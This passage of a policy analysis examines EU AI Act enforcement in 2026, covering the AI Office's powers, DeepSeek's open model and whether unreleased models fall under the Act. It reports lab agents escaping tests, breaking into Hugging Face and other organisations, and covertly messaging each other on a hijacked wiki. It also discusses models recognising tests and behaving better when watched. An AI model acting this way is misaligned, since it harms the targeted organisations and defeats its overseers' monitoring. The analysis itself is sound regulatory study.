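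Neither designation gave the Pentagon power over release. Anthropic went on selling Claude to the public, and the Pentagon could not order it to retrain the model or rewrite its terms. Government purchasing power can still hurt a company badly, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It kept both restrictions anyway, so the Pentagon did not get what it had asked for. Other suppliers may give in sooner. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about making such disputes public.

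### Italy blocks DeepSeek's app but not its model

The appeals court's argument about the next version does not help a government remove an existing one. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning. The licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

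The Garante asked DeepSeek on 28 January what personal data it collected and whether it stored that data in China. The companies behind the app answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, much as it had ordered OpenAI to do in 2023. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

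The model itself kept spreading, and Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their cloud services that same week. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had already counted more than 500 modified versions there, with 2.5 million downloads in total. The full model is about 700 gigabytes, which a fast office connection (one gigabit per second) can download in roughly an hour and a half. DeepSeek also published smaller versions that run on a laptop.

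The Garante's order concerned the data that Italians sent to DeepSeek. The Garante did not try to ban the model. Someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends DeepSeek no data, so the downloads did not defeat the order's purpose, though CEPS treats them as a failure of enforcement.

The problem would be much worse if the model itself were dangerous. CEPS cites a test by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which R1's safeguards were easy to get around, and anyone with a copy can also remove them with further training. If a published model could do what Mythos does, a data protection order would not stop people from using it to attack hospitals.

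CEPS expects open models to match the abilities of the best closed ones after about six months, and notes that the best closed model led by only 3.3% on a public leaderboard. That leaderboard ranks models by which answers people prefer, so it is poor evidence about hacking, where a small difference in skill can decide whether an attack works.

### What an order can still reach

Authorities can first go to the sites that host the files. CEPS argues that Hugging Face and GitHub should have legal duties of their own, because most people get open models through them. Under the Digital Services Act, a host can already become liable for illegal content that it knows about and leaves online, but an authority would still need a legal basis for treating the model as illegal. When the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, other users' copies stayed online. Hosts can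 recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing even one of a model's billions of parameters produces a different fingerprint.

App stores are easier for regulators to deal with because Apple and Google run the main ones. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy authority had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended. The app returned in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent Germans' data to China, but left them to decide whether to remove it. Pressure through app stores works best when the developer wants to return to the market. Even in Italy, where DeepSeek had denied that European law applied to it, the company later made a binding commitment to the competition authority to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can produce false information.

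Regulators can also act against businesses that build on a downloaded model, because they can find and penalise them. If a company in Milan puts R1 inside a CV-screening tool, it is the provider of that tool and will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements when they apply. An authority can order it to withdraw the tool without contacting DeepSeek. European privacy authorities also agreed in December 2024 that a company using someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it on unlawfully obtained personal data. Governments can most easily control their own use. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from official devices within weeks of R1's release, without needing the company's cooperation. None of these measures affects a person who runs the model privately at home.

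A developer can still change a version it has not yet published, and the AI Office can demand evaluations and safeguards for that version if the developer plans to offer it in the EU. A company with large European sales has good reason to comply, but one that earns little there may not. After Italy's order, DeepSeek published the weights of an improved R1 in May 2025 and of another model, V3.2, that December. Withholding a model from the EU also does not keep its files out. Meta's licence denied Europeans the right to use its multimodal Llama models, but a European could still copy the weights from someone who had them. Most users will switch to better models as they appear, but an attacker does not need to switch as long as the old copy can still break into the networks he wants to attack.

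## The AI Office begins to enforce, August 2026 onward

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Over the next four months it relied on the mildest of them, sending requests for information to more than 30 companies. By early December it had announced no compulsory evaluation, withdrawal or fine under these rules.

### Dialogue before formal steps

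The Office had spent the previous year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how each company assessed and reduced systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these dialogues remain the Office's "first tool of choice", and it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

Talking with developers has advantages while experts still disagree about what makes a good safety test. A developer can correct a weak risk assessment after a meeting without admitting a breach, and officials learn how the company works. But outsiders cannot check what changed, and a developer can refuse requests. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos,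 in the months before the powers took effect.

The Office also needs to hear about problems that developers do not mention. It opened three reporting channels, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and CADE Project's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describe:

- Anyone can use the Complaint Tool to report an AI system that the Office supervises, such as ChatGPT.
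- People who work with providers of AI systems or models can use the Whistleblower Tool to report suspected breaches securely.
- Companies that build on a general-purpose model have their own channel for reporting its developer, for instance over missing documentation, weak cybersecurity or an unreported incident.

The Whistleblower Tool may prove the most useful of these for internal models that customers never see. But a reporting form does not stop an employer from retaliating, and an engineer in San Francisco would still have to rely mainly on American law for protection.

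None of the channels suits independent researchers well. A biologist who gets dangerous answers from ChatGPT can report it through the Complaint Tool, but the tool covers only AI systems, not the models they run on. Only companies that build on a model can use the channel for reporting its developer. If she suspects that a developer skipped its safety tests, she can write to the Office or try to persuade the experts on the Scientific Panel to issue a formal alert.

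### The requests of 24 August

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed them two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend. The Commission did not name the recipients, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

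The Commission sent questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how they protected their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored how models were used after release. It did not send these questions to some leading developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. This gives developers a reason to be open in informal talks, since doing so may spare them a formal request.

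The other set of questions, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Some had not published the summary of training data that Article 53 requires, and others had not answered informal questions about copyright. Accounts differ slightly on how the two sets fit together. Borak writes that the 30 or so companies received questions on safety and security as well as training. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties, which suggests a common questionnaire with a longer version for the most advanced developers.

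The copyright questions are less urgent than those about stolen models, but they are a sensible place to start. Anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, so the Commission could prove a failure to publish one without testing anything. Proving that a developer's safeguards against theft were inadequate would be much harder.

### What a "simple request" obliges a company to do

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", a term with a particular meaning in other EU laws. Under the DSA, a company can leave a simple request unanswered without a fine, but it can be liable for a false or misleading answer. The Commission can then make the request binding by decision. If the company still refuses, it faces a fine and a further penalty for each day of delay.

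Microsoft went through both steps in 2024. On 14 March the Commission asked it about the risks of Bing's generative AI features. Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context* reported that the Commission received no response. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) announced a legally binding request, sent on 17 May with a deadline of 27 May. Microsoft therefore had more than two months from the first request before it had to answer.

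The AI Act's wording is stricter than Euractiv's account of it, which describes the same two steps, with a fine possible only after a company ignores the first request and the Commission sends another. Article 91, as published by the European Commission, does not distinguish between simple and binding requests. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

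Lawmakers did distinguish between simple requests and decisions in the rules for AI systems that the Office supervises. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* shows that the Office can ask for information about these systems "by simple request or by decision". Under *Article 75c*, it can impose daily penalties on a company that disobeys a decision.

| | Platforms under the DSA | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | General-purpose models |
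|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law separate simple requests from binding ones? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine for a misleading answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for ignoring a simple request? | No | Probably not | Yes, on the wording of Article 101 |
| Daily penalties for refusing a binding request? | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

It is doubtful that model developers can face periodic penalty payments, because Article 101 mentions them when it explains how to set the amount but authorises only fines. A developer that stays silent may therefore risk only one fine, however long it waits, while the operator of a chatbot could owe more for each day of delay.

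A developer that ignored the August request probably broke the law at once. The Commission would still be wise to send a firmer request before fining it, because fines require intent or negligence, and the company could argue in court that the word "simple" led it to think answering was optional.

A request also restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine. If a company ends a breach on 1 September 2026 and the Commission sends it a request about that breach on 1 September 2028, the deadline for a fine moves from September 2031 to September 2033 under the Commission's implementing regulation. Further requests can extend the deadline to September 2036 at most, apart from any time that a court case adds.

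### What followed the requests

The Commission's public language sharpened in September. AFP had described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible investigation in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). On 11 September, after more reports of AI agents escaping their developers' tests, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

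In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. This follows the Office's stated method of making a formal request after dialogue has failed to produce enough. The Commission has not published the companies' answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the requests changed how anyone protects or tests a model.

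The Office was still completing its procedures for AI systems such as ChatGPT. On 12 October the Commission published draft rules on how companies could see the evidence against them and how long the Commission had to fine them. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that comments closed on 9 November and that the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. The equivalent rules for models had been ready since July.

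### Thirty-six evaluators

The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the whole Office has 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The 36 and the 38 are probably two counts of the same group.

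If five to 15 companies develop models with systemic risk, as the drafters of the safety chapter assumed, 36 evaluators amount to two to seven per company. They have to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and each company may release several models a year. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

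The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described them as an expansion already under way, but Soares notes that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all the new staff joined the safety and compliance teams, and both teams worked only on models, the two teams would have 110 people, well short of the 160 or more that the policy organisation Pour Demain recommended for 2030. The Office also has to supervise AI systems such as ChatGPT.

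Outside experts can fill part of the gap. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can hire them for an evaluation by appointing members of the Scientific Panel directly, choosing from a standing list it draws up after a public call, or buying the service under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. The Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including one part of the contract for testing AI agents. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the Office on its testing.

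These arrangements would let a small office run more tests, but officials would still have to choose the tests, judge the results and defend their conclusions in court. A developer can also object that an expert lacks independence or the right qualifications. The Commission does not have to wait for the developer's agreement, but answering objections takes staff time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the Office should therefore concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

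### The pace of the first platform cases

The Digital Services Act offers the best comparison, because the Commission enforces it against many of the same companies.

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act rules on models |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2023 | August 2025 |
| Commission can enforce them | August 2023 | August 2026 |
| First formal request for information | October 2023, to X | August 2026 |
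| A large round of requests | January 2024, to 17 companies | August 2026, to more than 30 |
| First formal proceedings | December 2023, against X | None announced by early December 2026 |
| First fine | December 2025, against X | None announced by early December 2026 |

The AI Office took 22 days to send its first requests, while the Commission took about seven weeks under the DSA. Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024) reports that the first comparably large round of DSA requests came nearly five months after that law's duties began. But the AI Office had a head start, because developers' duties had already applied for a year and many developers had been talking to it.

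The Commission opened its case against X about 16 weeks after the DSA's duties began. The AI Office reached 16 weeks in late November, so in early December it was only slightly behind the DSA team's pace. Christoph points out that the DSA team was also larger and that some of its members had years of experience in competition cases. Much of the evidence against X was visible on the website, but officials cannot see how a developer tests a model unless the developer tells them or gives them access.

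Christoph argues that the early DSA cases influenced platforms before any led to a fine, because companies saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The AI Office has so far published much less about its cases. If its first fine took as long as the first one under the DSA, it would come in November 2028.

### Whether tests can justify removing a model

To defend the withdrawal of a model in court, the Commission would need evidence that the model could do serious harm, that its safeguards would not prevent this, and that a milder measure would not be enough. Tests provide much better evidence on the first point than on the others.

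On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people practise attacks. The two OpenAI models compromised this one without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised it.

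A result like this is hard to dispute as proof of a dangerous skill, since a model cannot break into a hardened network every time by luck. But the institute had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. A European regulator with the same result would still have to show that users could get past the safeguards on the public version, or that the model might attack somebody without being asked. If tests of the public version showed that its safeguards usually held, a judge might well ask why the Commission had not requested stronger ones instead of a withdrawal.

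A test result is less reliable when it shows no problem than when it shows one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A model might recognise a test from an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient password, and then behave better than it would for a customer.

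A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the share of real tasks on which a model misbehaves, *d* the chance that it recognises a test and behaves well, and *n* the number of independent tests. The chance that the testers see no misbehaviour at all is

(1 − *r*(1 − *d*))^*n*.

Suppose the model misbehaves on 1% of real tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and officials run 500 tests. If it never recognises a test, the chance that they miss the problem is below 1%. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, that chance rises to about 61%, and officials would need roughly 5,000 tests to bring it below 1%. If it recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the problem.

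This weakness mainly makes dangerous models harder to detect. It casts less doubt on a result showing that a model is dangerous. A developer accused because its model carried out a successful attack in a test can argue that the test was unrealistic, but it cannot easily argue that the model only pretended to be able to hack.

The Commission has some ways around the problem of models recognising tests. Its implementing regulation lets it ask for access "to inspect and modify the system state" while testers interact with the model. The testers could look inside the network for signs that the model has recognised a test, suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers are still developing such methods, and a court may hesitate to rely on them. The regulation also provides for companies to share information with the Commission in real time or close to it. Records of what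 a model did for real customers would avoid the problem, but they would raise privacy questions.

Without a decisive test, expert reviewers may be able to offer only a best guess about whether a developer's safety claim is right. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models might pursue aims it did not intend. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the evaluator METR gave its best guess that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

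Under a licence regime, such a review could justify refusing a release. The AI Office could not easily request a withdrawal on the same evidence, because METR thought the risk was probably low. METR's reasoning may also not hold for long, since a more capable model would need a new safety argument if weak capabilities are what keep the current one safe.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports the Office's decision to begin with information requests, because a company's unpublished records can reveal a weakness that outsiders would miss. The Office can compel a company to hand over such records, while METR needed Anthropic's consent.

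Such records could also help the Commission fine a developer for assessing a model's danger badly. This case is easier to make because Article 55 requires an adequate assessment, so the Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. Internal messages showing that staff had doubted a test and released the model anyway would be good evidence of that breach. The messages alone would not justify a withdrawal, but they would make one much easier to defend if an evaluation also showed a dangerous ability and weak safeguards.

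### Are the powers enough?

The Commission thinks its AI rules are enough. In September, when journalists asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The powers in Articles 91 to 93 partly support this claim.

Critics mostly doubt that the AI Office will use its powers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, calls the information requests "a necessary first step" but argues that they are not enough on their own to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees with the Commission that the legal powers exist. He wants the Commission to give the Office the political backing, money and technical expertise to use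 them immediately.

Backing enforcement politically could expose the EU to American retaliation. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most developers of the leading models are American, so a large fine or a withdrawal could bring a similar response. Information requests are less likely to provoke one, which may be one reason to start with them. But if companies conclude that the Commission will never go further, they will have less reason to answer fully.

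Four months is too short to show that the Office is unwilling to act. It would need answers from companies before it could justify an evaluation, and the DSA cases began the same way. A better test will be how it responds to a company that gives an incomplete answer or still has not published its training-data summary. These breaches are the easiest to prove, so failing to pursue them would be a bad sign for harder cases.

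Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers restricting a model's availability one of the Act's strongest tools, but he points out that a developer can reply that it has fixed the fault or replaced the model. More determined enforcement would not solve this problem. He suggests that regulators specify the safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has dealt with a safety problem. A developer could also make a binding commitment to apply that safeguard to its later models, which withdrawing a single model would not achieve.

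## The 2026 laboratory incidents and models not yet on the market

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and Soares reports that a Google model entered the systems of three companies. The Hugging Face case is especially awkward for regulators because OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the "broadest confirmed role" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). OpenAI (2026) called it a prototype that it had never intended to release, and deactivated it after the incident.

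The AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but this model had never been available to customers. Whether the AI Act applies to it depends on a few clauses that lawmakers wrote with ordinary products in mind.

### The clauses on research and testing

California's SB 53 expressly requires developers to report on the risks of models they use internally. The AI Act has no such rule, so lawyers have to work out from its definitions whether it covers internal use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out the arguments on both sides and considers the question open.

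Under the Act, duties for an AI system begin when a company places it on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For a general-purpose model, however, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU in the course of business, even for free. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* concludes that a model's provider, wherever it is based, comes under the Act only once the model is on the market.

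Three further provisions protect research:

- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.
- Article 3(63) removes models from the definition of a general-purpose model while developers use them for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market".

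Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions. A model's escape onto the internet does not fall under that exception, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape is neither planned nor part of the system's purpose.

Under Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and offers that system or puts it into service, the model counts as being on the market. The recital exempts a model that the developer uses for "purely internal processes", provided these are not essential to providing others with a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk, under the same recital, should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

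Suppose a developer uses its most powerful model only to sort the company's own bug reports. The model meets the conditions for the internal exemption, but it also belongs to the systemic-risk category, which should always have duties. The order of the recital's sentences suggests that the exemption is for less powerful models. But the recital ends by repeating that the definition of a general-purpose model does not cover a model used only for research before it reaches the market. If such a model is not a general-purpose model, it cannot be one with systemic risk.

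Recitals also carry less weight than articles. As Pistillo notes, the EU's Court of Justice uses them to interpret unclear rules but does not let them override an article. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission cannot rely on recital 97, even if the recital favours the Commission.

### The argument that duties begin with training

The Commission told Soares that the developer of an advanced model must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that the documentation and copyright duties apply over the same period, and counts all later development and use as part of a model's life.

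Parts of the EU AI Act support the view that its obligations apply before a model is on the market. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Before it finishes training a model, a developer may have to notify the Commission that the model will cross the compute threshold. The Code of Practice also lets a signatory continue developing a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. These rules would achieve little if a company could ignore them until it released the model.

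But Pistillo warns against confusing a duty to manage a model's risks before its release with a duty towards a model that the company never releases. If a developer launches a model in September, the Commission can reasonably ask what it did about the risks in June. That does not settle whether the Commission could ask the same if the developer cancelled the launch. Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a company arguably has no provider's duties towards a model it keeps to itself, even if it sells others.

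Pistillo, who works at the testing organisation Apollo Research, offers a way round this problem:

1. A developer builds an unreleased model into an internal system, such as an agent that writes code.
2. It lets its staff in Dublin use the agent for their work, which puts the system into service for the company's own use in the EU.
3. Under recital 97, the model inside the agent now counts as being on the market.
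4. The developer therefore has a provider's duties towards the model.

The first step is easy to satisfy. Companies rarely use a model on its own, and the European Commission considers that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system. The second step is weaker because the developer could restrict the agent to its staff in California. Pistillo points out that the Act also covers a foreign system if people use its output in the EU, for instance if the Californian staff send research results to Dublin. But that rule covers only systems, so the developer's duties towards the model would again rest on the recital.

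The Act's purpose is also an argument for covering models used only internally. If internal use brought duties for systems but never for general-purpose models, a company would have to follow the rules for a CV-screening tool that its own personnel department uses, but would have no duties for a far more capable model helping to design its successor. Pistillo calls this a distortion of enforcement. Andrš likewise warns companies against assuming that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

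### The argument that testing is exempt

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes the opposite view. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He considers it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service, and says that lawmakers never foresaw such escapes.

Scannell's reading of the text is the more natural one. Article 2(8) names testing, and a developer whose model breaks out of a test has not supplied that model to anyone. Companies also need to know in advance which conduct can lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover. A broader reading could even make testing less safe, if developers avoided difficult tests for fear that a bad result could bring penalties.

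This position is weak because it would let a developer run a model for years on valuable internal work and describe it all as research. Pistillo argues that the exclusions do not cover such use, because Article 2(8) stops applying when a company puts a system into service, and Article 2(6) covers only scientific research, which the Act distinguishes from research aimed at a product.

The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law. That law treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. It treats scaling up a production process as product research. Pistillo would exempt a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not one that a company uses to improve its training methods for the next commercial model.

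The comparison has limits. Some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and the GDPR treats privately funded applied research as scientific. A model that discovers a new way of learning may advance both science and a company's products. OpenAI's prototype is also hard to classify. The company called it a research model, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company runs such security tests partly to decide which safeguards its products need.

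A Commission official, speaking anonymously, described a narrower position than the Commission's formal one. The Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but it could act if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, which explains why an unreleased model can matter to the public. But laboratory safety laws require precautions before a virus gets out, while on the official's account the Office could act only after a model had escaped.

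This compromise also has the least support in the text. The test under the Act is whether a company supplied a model, and an escape does not count as supply just because it harms European customers. The effect on the EU would be a good reason for the Commission to pursue a case over which it already had jurisdiction, but it does not obviously create jurisdiction.

### Three models and three readings

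The disagreement matters more for some models than for others.

| Model | If testing is exempt until release | If internal use can count as release | If duties run from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never released | No duties | Duties once people in the EU use it for ordinary work, but not during tests alone | Duties on a literal reading, though the official would act only after an escape |
| Released later | Duties begin at release | Duties begin at release or at earlier internal use in the EU | Duties also cover training and testing |
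| Internal, but helps run a public product | Duties if it forms part of the product, otherwise disputed | Duties in most cases | Duties |

OpenAI's prototype is the clearest example of a model that was never released. OpenAI trained and tested it, and has not said that staff used it for ordinary work. Under Pistillo's approach, it probably stays outside the Act. Only the Commission's reading covers it, and the definition in Article 3(63) is a serious obstacle to that reading. The prototype fails the basic test of having been placed on the market, even if one could argue that the definition's exclusion for research models does not apply to it. That exclusion covers models only "before" they reach the market, which seems to assume that they will.

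The Commission has a better case when a developer later releases the model. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before launching it in 2023. Suppose a developer starts training a model in January 2027, the model escapes from a test in June, and the developer launches it in September. If testing is exempt, the escape itself cannot be a breach, though the developer must still have assessed the risks properly by September. On the Commission's reading, poor containment in June could already breach Article 55.

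Under this reading, the developer's duties in June would depend on whether it later released the model, which it may not have decided by then. The company could therefore avoid liability for the escape by cancelling the launch. Cancelling might be good for the public, but it would also erase the breach. Applying duties from pre-training to every sufficiently powerful model would avoid this problem, but lawmakers did not clearly write that rule.

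The third case is a model that customers cannot access but that checks every answer from a public chatbot before they see it. The chatbot could not operate in the same way without this model, so the internal-process exemption in recital 97 does not apply. Because the model is part of a system on the market, even a lawyer who considers testing exempt might accept that the company has duties for it. A model that only writes software for the chatbot's next version is harder to classify, because the company may rely on it heavily but customers would still have a chatbot without it.

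The Commission may not need to win any of these arguments to bring a case over Hugging Face. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI's July statement contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with the "pre-release" prototype, which implies that customers already had access to it. If it was available in the EU by then, tests of it would no longer be exempt under Article 2(8), which covers only the period before release. The Commission could then ask whether OpenAI had adequately managed the risks of a model it was selling. OpenAI could reply that the prototype did most of the damage, but that would affect the size of a fine more than whether the Act applied.

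### What developers must report, and when

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
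- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition refers to incidents involving AI systems, although the duty in Article 55 falls on providers of models. The Commission has drafted guidance on reporting by providers of high-risk systems, but Freshfields notes that it does not cover the separate duty for models. Model developers have had a reporting form since 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. However, the form cannot settle whether a developer has to report a particular incident.

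The Code of Practice adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to tracking and reporting incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. A developer that has not signed only has to meet the vaguer standard of reporting without undue delay.

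The Hugging Face break-in fits these rules fairly well. OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July. It disclosed its role publicly on 21 July and also informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026) argue that the law required OpenAI to report the incident but may not require reports of future ones.

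### The May incident that OpenAI did not report

In May, OpenAI models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In September, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not formally reported it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the EU's rules, but acknowledges that the AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

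That uncertainty makes it too early to conclude that OpenAI broke the law. If the models damaged RubyGems or compromised its security, OpenAI should probably have reported the incident. If they used a public service in an unexpected way without harming anyone, OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. The Commission has not published enough about the incident for outsiders to tell which happened.

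In another incident that spring, with even less obvious consequences, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company later filed a report with the Commission, whose spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when. As The Next Web points out, Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before they spoke publicly. If the 15-day limit ran from when they learned of it, the report was probably late.

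But the limit may not have applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that agents filling a wiki with messages fits neither of the Code's two categories well. Nobody stole anything, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI treated the wiki incident as misalignment, whereas it had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident.

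Both incidents also occurred before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its power to impose fines. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish it for missing a deadline before then. The Commission would probably reply that the duty to report continues after the deadline, so a report still missing in September was a continuing breach.

### Why the next incident may go unreported

Each company decides whether an incident meets the definition, which mostly covers harm that has already occurred. Suppose an agent obtains the passwords to a hospital's network, and its developer stops the agent before it uses them. Nobody has died and the hospital still works, so the developer might conclude that it doesn't have to report the incident. Yet the AI Office would learn more about possible future accidents from this near miss than from many incidents that caused minor damage. Aviation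 authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

If the agent's model is unreleased, the developer can also argue that Article 55 imposes no duties on it for that model. The Code's commitment to report before release may not help, because the Code is voluntary and sets out how to comply with duties in the Act. A company that believes the Act does not apply will say that the Code does not apply either.

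A company also cannot report what it has not noticed. Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office uncovered what was happening on the German wiki. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts on the AI Office's Scientific Panel told the Commission's Henna Virkkunen in October that leading developers' security practices were inadequate and that many incidents might be going unreported. A stricter reporting duty would need to come with a duty to monitor internal tests. Otherwise, a developer with poor monitoring would report fewer incidents and could look safer than a careful competitor.

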